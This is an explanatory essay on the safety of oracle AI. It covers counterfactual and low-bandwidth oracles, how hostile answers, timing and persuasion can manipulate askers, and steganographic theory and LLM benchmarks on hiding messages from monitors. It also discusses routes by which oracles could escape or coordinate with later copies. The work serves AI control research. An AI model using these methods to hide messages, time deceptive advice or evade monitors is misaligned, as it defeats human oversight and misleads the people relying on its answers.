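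For some decisions p is large, and then even one bit is too much. Suppose a company asks an oracle whether a newly trained AI is safe to switch on, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. The answer "no" does no harm, but a hostile oracle can say "yes" exactly when the AI is unsafe, so the chance of disaster is 10%. The company would have faced the same risk if it had switched the AI on without asking. But if it would have waited without the oracle's assurance, the one-bit answer has raised its risk from zero to 10%. A cap on the answer's length limits how precisely the oracle can choose among the asker's options, but it doesn't make any of those options less dangerous.

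### Removing the reason to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, does not limit the answer's length. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which is called an *erasure*. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When there is no erasure, the oracle is shut down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. It can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote.

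Suppose the question is what some quantity F will be, such as a company's profit, and the oracle answers o. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected score to an honest forecast. One example is S = −(F − o)². Its expected value is −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)², which is highest when o equals E[F], the expected value of F. Since only erasures count, the oracle reports the value it expects F to have *if nobody sees the answer*.

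When this works, the oracle has no reason to search the possible answers for a harmful one, so the factor of 2ⁿ no longer matters in the same way. An accurate answer can still do harm by accident. The asker can also pose several questions at once by adding up their scores.

The drawback is that every question needs an outcome that a machine can score. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, they must be prepared to test it whenever there is an erasure. Armstrong suggested that the foundation could compare research projects by committing to fund two random ones for a year after each erasure and compare their results. It could then ask the oracle which project it expects to beat the others most consistently. The oracle also learns from only one question in a hundred if erasures happen 1% of the time.

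Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit, because investors and customers reacted to it. The profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the network predicted 6.

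The network trained only on erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published predictions were still wrong, because each company earned 30% more than predicted once the prediction was published. By the experiment's formula, the typical error over all the companies is about 4.4. An oracle rewarded for published predictions would have learned to predict 10.5 for the company that would otherwise have earned 6, because publishing that prediction would have made the company earn 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

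The counterfactual oracle therefore avoids self-fulfilling answers, but its forecasts are for a world in which it said nothing. In this example the loss is small, because every profit grows by the same proportion, so the ranking of the companies stays correct. A forecast of something people would try to prevent, such as a bank run, could be much further off. The experiment also can't show that the design stops manipulation, because a network this simple couldn't have planned any.

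### Several oracles and chains of forecasts

A second oracle can undo the protection. Suppose an erasure hides the first oracle's forecast, so the asker puts the same question to another oracle and reads its reply. The first oracle can anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read a forecast, and that forecast may be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure.

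In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers would go unread too, so that the asker could safely ask again. Armstrong objected that the oracle would then be describing a very strange world. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million, and an asker frustrated by them may behave oddly. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer.

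Another reader raised a problem that can arise without any contact between oracles. An oracle might reason that others like it think the same way, so if it sends a message that helps oracles escape, an earlier one probably did too. The earlier oracle may already be free and about to release the current one just before it is shut down. The current oracle's message can't cause this but would be evidence for it, and some theories of rational choice treat such evidence as a reason to act. An episodic reward doesn't remove this motive, because the release would come within the episode.

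Entries to Armstrong's contest ran into similar trouble. One proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message that the asker, a week later, would write to their past self. The same entrant warned against chaining these forecasts so that each week's message passed on the next week's. If a hostile AI eventually appeared in the world where the oracle stayed silent, it could write the last message in the chain and influence people long before it existed. Participants in the discussion proposed breaking the chain by stopping all oracle use after any erasure, for as long as the hidden forecast was meant to cover. But a hostile AI that appeared within a single forecast's range could still send its message back.

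Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder form of this problem. Suppose one of the permitted answers would lead people to stop a hostile AI that is about to appear. If that AI survived, it could give the oracle the maximum reward, so the oracle would recommend something else, and a short answer would be enough to do that.

Another entry used a counterfactual oracle to build something like HCH. After an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle's reward would depend on how well its hidden answer matched the person's. A reader worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions so as to make the main answer easier to predict. The oracle has no reason to do this if each answer earns a reward only for its own question, so safety again depends on whether the oracle optimizes its reward on one question at a time.

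### How longer messages influence people

The theory doesn't establish how much a message of a given length influences real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, researchers used 19 language models to try to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

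Some participants read a single 200-word message, about 1,100 bits, instead of talking to the model. The conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average.

| Model | Extra effect of a conversation over a 200-word message | Implied effect of the message | Implied effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.94 points (41%) | about 7 points | about 10 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.60 points (52%) | about 7 points | about 10.5 points |

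The short message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. Cutting a conversation down to 200 words would reduce a manipulator's influence, but much less than it would reduce the number of bits. The comparison doesn't isolate length, because a conversation also lets the model respond to what people say. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Length probably matters because it leaves room for more claims. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. At that rate, a message with room for one claim would have little effect, although people might react differently to a single alarming claim.

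Fact-checking would not have removed most of this influence, since 81% of the claims were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An oracle limited to true statements can still choose which ones to mention.

One of the training methods shows how much influence a few bits of choice can have. At each turn, a model wrote 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Picking one reply in 12 takes 3.6 bits, or about 25 bits over seven turns. This selection raised the persuasive effect of two open-source models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Gains for the leading commercial models were smaller, perhaps because their 12 replies were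 more alike. A hostile deliberator could influence people in the same way while sending only replies that an ordinary model might have written.

These experiments measured small changes of opinion among people with little at stake, so they can't supply a value for p. They also don't show whether persuasion stops below some length, because nobody tested messages of one sentence or ten digits. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models have since become more persuasive than skilled professionals.

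### Chess players with untrustworthy advisers

Chess allows a more direct test of hostile advice, because programs already play far better than any person. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving a player an adviser designed to make them either win or lose. The player knows the probability of each kind of adviser but not which one they have. Advice could be one move, several moves, or moves with reasons, so the experiment could measure the effect of message length. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to a suggested one, which would show whether the advice changed their move.

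The proposal is to find how likely an adviser must be to be friendly for its advice to be useful. If players should ignore any adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be worse news for oracle AI than a 20% threshold. A hostile adviser can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening, so it has to find moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. A friendly adviser can also have trouble persuading the player, because the best move may look strange and a hostile adviser could give the same explanation for a bad one.

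Miller and colleagues used a simpler game to show when an adviser can earn trust. A player opens two doors, one after the other, and the adviser recommends a door each time. One door hides a large prize (say $100), another a small prize (say $10), and the rest nothing. A hostile adviser would never reveal the $100, because the most it could do afterwards is cost the player $10. A player who finds the large prize therefore knows that the adviser is friendly.

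Now suppose another door hides a trap that costs $1,000, but only if the player opens it second. A hostile adviser will gladly give up the $100 to be trusted with the second choice, so a friendly adviser can't prove that it is friendly. With 32 doors, each recommendation takes five bits in both versions of the game, so a cap on length makes no difference. An episodic reward would make a difference, because an adviser that cares only about the current door has no reason to give up $100 for a later advantage.

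People have since tried something similar on a very small scale. *Deception Chess* describes a game from November 2023 in which a player with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones played against a computer. The advisers could say as much as they liked over about two and a half hours. The player won, but was 70% confident by the end that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had planned to build trust and betray the player later, but the computer's position collapsed before there was a chance. The deceiver had also tried to discredit a suggestion from the honest adviser by making up a danger to the player's queen, which turned out to be real.

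The player had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and found this much easier than thinking of good moves. This is mildly encouraging, but the advisers were only somewhat stronger than the player. The organiser managed only one more game, in which a beginner who was short of time followed a deceptive adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, and lost.

A larger experiment measured how much a very short message can achieve when the player always obeys it. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two equally weak chess programs play each other, while a much stronger program could replace only a few of White's moves. Each figure is the average score over a million games, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

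| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random times | 0.585 |
| One move at a well-chosen time | 0.705 |
| Two moves at well-chosen times | 0.822 |

A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits. In a 40-move game, choosing when to speak adds about five more. The total is ten bits, the same as for naming one of the foundation's 1,024 projects. Nearly all the benefit came from the timing. One well-timed move helped more than five given at random times, although the same strong program chose every move.

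A hostile helper could use timing as the friendly one in Keren's experiment did, by giving sound advice or staying silent until a single bad move would lose the game, then recommending that move. A list of permitted answers does not prevent this if the oracle can choose when to answer. The asker has to fix the time of each answer in advance or count the choice of timing towards the cap.

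## Hidden messages inside permitted answers

A deliberator can convey information by when it answers, which the asker may not count as part of the answer. It can also hide a message in its choice of words, and that message may be meant for someone other than the asker. Hiding the existence of a message is called steganography. The standard example comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1984 described two prisoners planning an escape through messages that a warden inspects. In a consultation, the deliberator is the sender and the asker is the warden. The receiver might be another AI that processes the answer, an outsider who reads what the foundation publishes, or a later copy of the deliberator.

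A later copy is a particular problem for an oracle with an episodic reward, because its designers want it to treat each question separately. If the foundation pastes last year's answers into this year's question, their wording can serve as a memory.

### How much room the wording leaves

Suppose a reply has ten places where either of two words would sound equally natural. It then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 wordings, all of which recommend Project 417. The choice among them can carry ten bits on top of the ten that name the project, so the deliberator sends 20 bits and the foundation notices only ten. In general,

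H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

The last term, the entropy of the wording given the meaning, is the *hidden capacity*. Concise answers have less of it.

A sender who wants to stay hidden has to use each wording about as often as an honest deliberator would, so hidden capacity depends on the entropy of those choices and not just on the number of wordings. If honest deliberators use one wording half the time and the rest of the time choose evenly among 1,023 others, the entropy is about six bits. A sender could still convey ten bits by using all 1,024 equally, but the usual wording would then appear in only about one answer in a thousand, and anyone with a record of past replies might notice.

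### A test for secrecy

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how noticeable such a change is. Let C(x) be the probability that an innocent deliberator writes the text x, and S(x) the probability that a deliberator with a hidden message writes it. The *relative entropy* between the two is

D = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x))

D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also the average number of extra digits per reply that a code uses when it is designed for S but the replies follow C. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) use Cachin's test and call a method perfectly secure if D is zero. No statistical test or human reader can then do better than guessing which distribution a reply came from.

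Suppose an innocent deliberator writes "Fund Project 417" 90% of the time and "Project 417 should get the grant" 10% of the time. A deliberator that uses both equally often can send one hidden bit per answer. The relative entropy D between the innocent split and the equal one is 0.53 bits. An observer who never accuses an innocent deliberator must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2⁻ᴰ. This minimum is 69% for one answer, but relative entropy adds up over independent answers, so it falls to 2.5% for ten. A deliberator that wants perfect security must keep the 90/10 split, which limits it to 0.47 hidden bits per answer.

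### How capacity grows with length

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved that a method of hiding messages is perfectly secure exactly when it is a *coupling* between innocent text and the message, once encryption has made the message look like random digits. A coupling links two random quantities without changing how either behaves by itself. For example, someone could toss two fair coins separately, or glue them together so that they always land the same way up. A person who sees only one coin can't tell which happened.

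Some couplings transmit more than others. The information that the text gives the receiver about the message is

I = H(message) + H(text) − H(message and text together)

The message fixes the first term and perfect security fixes the second, so the best method minimizes the third, using what is called a *minimum entropy coupling*. Two separate coins have a joint entropy of two bits and reveal nothing about each other, while the glued coins have a joint entropy of one bit and each reveals the other completely.

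The entropy of a text grows in proportion to its length, and so does the capacity of a perfectly secure method. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, proved that the number of hidden bits per symbol can approach the entropy of the source, which is the most that is possible. Their proof covers sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and the sender only has to know that limit. The totals can be large. By Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' estimate, 30 seconds of computer-generated speech could hide about 225,000 bits, or roughly 40,000 words of English. (The paper gives the figure as 225 kilobytes, but that is several times the entropy of the speech by its own measurements, so it presumably means kilobits.)

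But if the sender's model of innocent text is slightly wrong, the amount they can safely hide grows only with the square root of the text's length. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes this *square root law*.

A simplified version of the model in Ker's proof shows why. An answer has n symbols, each a free choice between two options, and innocent deliberators pick the first 60% of the time. A sender who knows this can hide H(0.6) = 0.97 bits per symbol. Another sender wrongly believes the split is 50/50. It hides one bit in each of m symbols, which therefore come out 50/50, and leaves the rest alone. The observer knows the true split but not which symbols the sender used.

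The observer's best test is to count how often the first option appears. In answers without a hidden message, the count averages 0.6n, with a standard deviation of 0.49√n. A hidden message lowers the average by 0.1m, or about 0.2 × m/√n standard deviations. To keep the shift at the same number of standard deviations in a longer text, the sender can increase m only in proportion to √n.

If the sender accepts a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, m equals √n. An observer who thinks a hidden message is as likely as not will then be wrong about 46% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

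| Sender's model of innocent text | Hidden bits in 100 symbols | Hidden bits in 10,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (60/40) | 97 | 9,710 |
| Wrong (50/50) | 10 | 100 |

If the sender kept using one symbol in ten, the longer answer would hide 1,000 bits, but the count would shift by two standard deviations and the observer would be wrong only 15% of the time. In an answer of a million symbols, the count would shift by 20 standard deviations and the observer would almost certainly detect the hidden message.

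These figures depend on the constants. A sender who believed the split was 58/42 could hide about five times as much at the same risk, though the total would still grow with the square root. In ordinary prose, the meaning determines most of the characters, so 10,000 characters contain far fewer than 10,000 free choices.

Ker's theorem holds for any fixed error in the sender's model. If m grows faster than √n, some detector eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate, and if it grows more slowly, every detector eventually fails. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the law to sources in which each symbol depends on the one before. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on three real methods of hiding data, and the detectors of the time performed as it predicts.

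The law also applies to a message spread over many answers. An observer who separately judges 100 answers, each 100 symbols long, might miss ten bits in each, or 1,000 in total. Examined together, the answers amount to one text of 10,000 symbols, in which the sender can safely hide only about 100 bits. The foundation therefore has a reason to keep old answers and examine them together, although in 2010 Ker knew of no good general method for combining the evidence.

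### Which law applies to an AI

The square root law is realistic for photographs because nobody knows the exact probability of any particular photograph. But a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. If innocent text means whatever this model would normally write, anyone with access to those probabilities has the exact distribution, and the capacity for hidden messages grows in proportion to the length of the text.

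Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are often unrealistic. What people normally write changes with time and context, and even good generative models imitate complicated sources imperfectly. These errors protect the asker only if someone can detect them, so an asker who knows normal text no better than the deliberator does should plan for the linear law.

The observer may not even have a sample of innocent text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that observers usually lack one for the reasoning that language models write before they answer. To collect a sample, someone would already have to know which pieces of reasoning hide something. Normal reasoning also differs between models, so examples from one may be a poor guide to another.

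They suggest measuring what a text enables its readers to do. The observer gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and measures how much the text improves each one's performance on some task. The difference is the *steganographic gap*:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(trusted reader)

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to use private code words when it reasoned about a series of coin flips. The written reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points but an untrained reader's by only about four, so about 92% of the useful information was hidden. When any capable reader could pick up the signal, such as the tone of a summary, they found that it helped the intended reader no more than an untrained one.

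However, the observer has to test the right task. In another experiment, the same disguised reasoning showed almost no gap when the task was to find the answer to a problem, but a large gap when the task was to tell whether the writer had mentioned being evaluated. The method also misses any message that takes effect only after the test ends.

### Removing the choice of wording

A fixed list of answers, such as the ten-digit project codes, makes H(wording | meaning) zero, so no one has to detect hidden messages in the wording. People who prefer sentences can have one standard sentence for each code, as long as the foundation's own program prints it.

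Standard wording can also cover longer replies. A form might ask for a project, a confidence level from one to five and the main risk from a list of 16. The reply would then carry up to 16.3 bits, and the foundation could read all of them. But the deliberator couldn't use the form to give a warning that its designers didn't foresee.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) examined a similar remedy for a customer who gives confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else. The program has to send its owner a copy of the bill, and could leak the data through the bill's details. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To remove the leak completely, the customer would have to work out the bill from the owner's published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse the job.

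An asker who needs a free-text answer can have a person or model that shares no secret with the deliberator reword it. If the new wording depends only on the answer's meaning, no message hidden in the original wording survives. The rewriter has to be independent of the deliberator, because copies of one program can coordinate without communicating. The rewriter also reads the whole original answer, so it is exposed to any attack in the text.

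In theory, a few changes to a text may sometimes be enough to destroy a hidden message. Li and Craver (2011) found in *A square-root law for active wardens* that when no secret key protects a hidden channel, the number of changes needed to disrupt it grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. If the constant is one, 10 changes would be enough for 100 symbols and 100 changes for 10,000, so the share of the text that has to change falls from 10% to 1%. A shared key can prevent this, but Ker reports that to stay within the square root law, the key has to grow at least in proportion to the hidden message, so sender and receiver need a lot of secret shared context.

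In practice, rewording has worked less well. Anwar and colleagues trained models to hide one fact about each applicant in summaries of loan applications, then had another model reword the summaries. Light rewording left most of the hidden signals readable. Heavy rewording weakened the signals in layout and word choice but barely affected those carried by the meaning. Even a perfect rewriter would preserve those, because it would keep the meaning unchanged.

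Heavy rewording also damaged the summaries' content. A language model compared 600 pairs of texts and judged that important content had suffered in 16% of them, versus 3% after light rewording. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, a twelvefold error.

The damage also pushed decisions toward acceptance. In a separate test on summaries with nothing hidden in them, heavy rewording lowered a reader's accuracy on applications that should have been rejected from 67% to 59%, and slightly raised it on those that should have been accepted. The rewording had replaced precise figures with vague phrases, and those figures were often the reason for a rejection. The foundation would face the same danger if it had a report on Project 417 reworded, because the warnings might be lost first.

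### What remains when the wording is fixed

A deliberator that cannot choose its wording can still choose which answer to give. Suppose 32 of the 1,024 projects are so close in quality that nobody could object to any of them. The deliberator can then send five hidden bits through its choice of which one to recommend. Over 1,000 such decisions, it can send 5,000 bits, or about 900 words of English, even though each recommendation is sound.

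The foundation could take away this choice by having a machine collect the names of all 32 projects and publish one at random. But a list of 32 projects out of 1,024 can carry about 200 bits, so the machine would have to keep the list secret from everyone else, including the foundation's other AI systems.

Other signals lie outside the answer. Lampson used the term *covert channel* for anything that can carry information but was not intended to, such as a program's effect on the speed of the computer it runs on, which another program on that computer can detect. Lampson noted that any nonzero effect, however small and noisy, can carry information reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

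In a consultation, a refusal and the response time can both act as signals. The table assumes that a reply arrives within a one-minute window and that an outsider can see its arrival time to the second.

| What the outsider can see | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A project code | 1,024 | 10 |
| A project code or a refusal | 1,025 | 10.001 |
| A project code or a refusal, and the second it arrives | 61,500 | 15.9 |

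The option to refuse adds almost no capacity when the list of permitted answers is long, but it raises the capacity of a yes/no answer from one bit to 1.6. The timing of the reply adds nearly six bits in either case. The foundation can remove both signals by holding every reply until the minute is over and treating a refusal as a vote for a default project.

Lampson's general rule, *masking*, works the same way: the customer decides in advance everything the program can feed into such channels, and the operating system enforces the decision. This may mean slowing the program down or adding pointless work to hide its real activity. Lampson expected this to be very inefficient in some cases, and suggested that customers who could tolerate some leakage should limit the capacity of the covert channels instead. An answer cap that counts every distinguishable reply does this, because the open and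 hidden parts of a reply together can't exceed the cap. Someone still has to identify every channel, and Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to do so even in a moderately complex system.

### What language models can do

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 found that language models could hide short messages under some conditions but were poor at hiding extended reasoning. Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, found that leading models couldn't get a short message past a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could when the researchers gave them extra advantages. By contrast, *The steganographic potentials of language models* (2025) reports that commercial models, when asked to, could hide messages of up to 24 bits that mostly went undetected, although the best accuracy was only 65%. Open models trained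 for the purpose managed four bits. The studies used different tasks and monitors, which may explain why their results differ.

*NEST* (2026) covers 34 models and distinguishes hiding known content in an innocent text from secretly working out a problem while writing about something else. Claude Opus 4.5 could hide eight single digits perfectly, or about 27 bits if the digits are random. No model could sustain the secret problem-solving, and models did better when they wrote meaningless filler before answering. The same models could hide content they already had, so capacity wasn't the obstacle. An oracle that finishes its thinking before it writes would need only the ability to hide known content.

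Training can improve that skill. *StegoBench* (2026) tested 18 known schemes and found that models learned some very accurately and others hardly at all. Small and medium-sized models often did as well as larger ones on the learnable schemes, so an asker can't rule out hidden messages just because the deliberator is weak.

Most of these experiments told or trained models to hide something, so they measure ability rather than inclination. The two can differ. In six of 644 trials in *NEST*, GPT-5.2 explicitly refused to hide a message and then produced a partly valid one anyway. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the measured abilities are better treated as a minimum.

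Anthropic has tested whether the reasoning a model writes while solving mathematics problems contains hidden content that nobody asked for. Another model rewords the reasoning, and the researchers train fresh models on each version. If the original wording contained hidden help, the models trained on the reworded version should do worse. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, models trained on the two versions performed nearly identically, solving about 86% of problems on the first attempt.

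This is some evidence that the model's success in mathematics didn't depend on content hidden in its wording. But Anwar and colleagues object that the test works only if rewording removes hidden content. If the content survives, both sets of models learn from it and their scores match anyway. The test also detects only reasoning that a model hides for its own use, because a message to somebody else need not affect the mathematics score.
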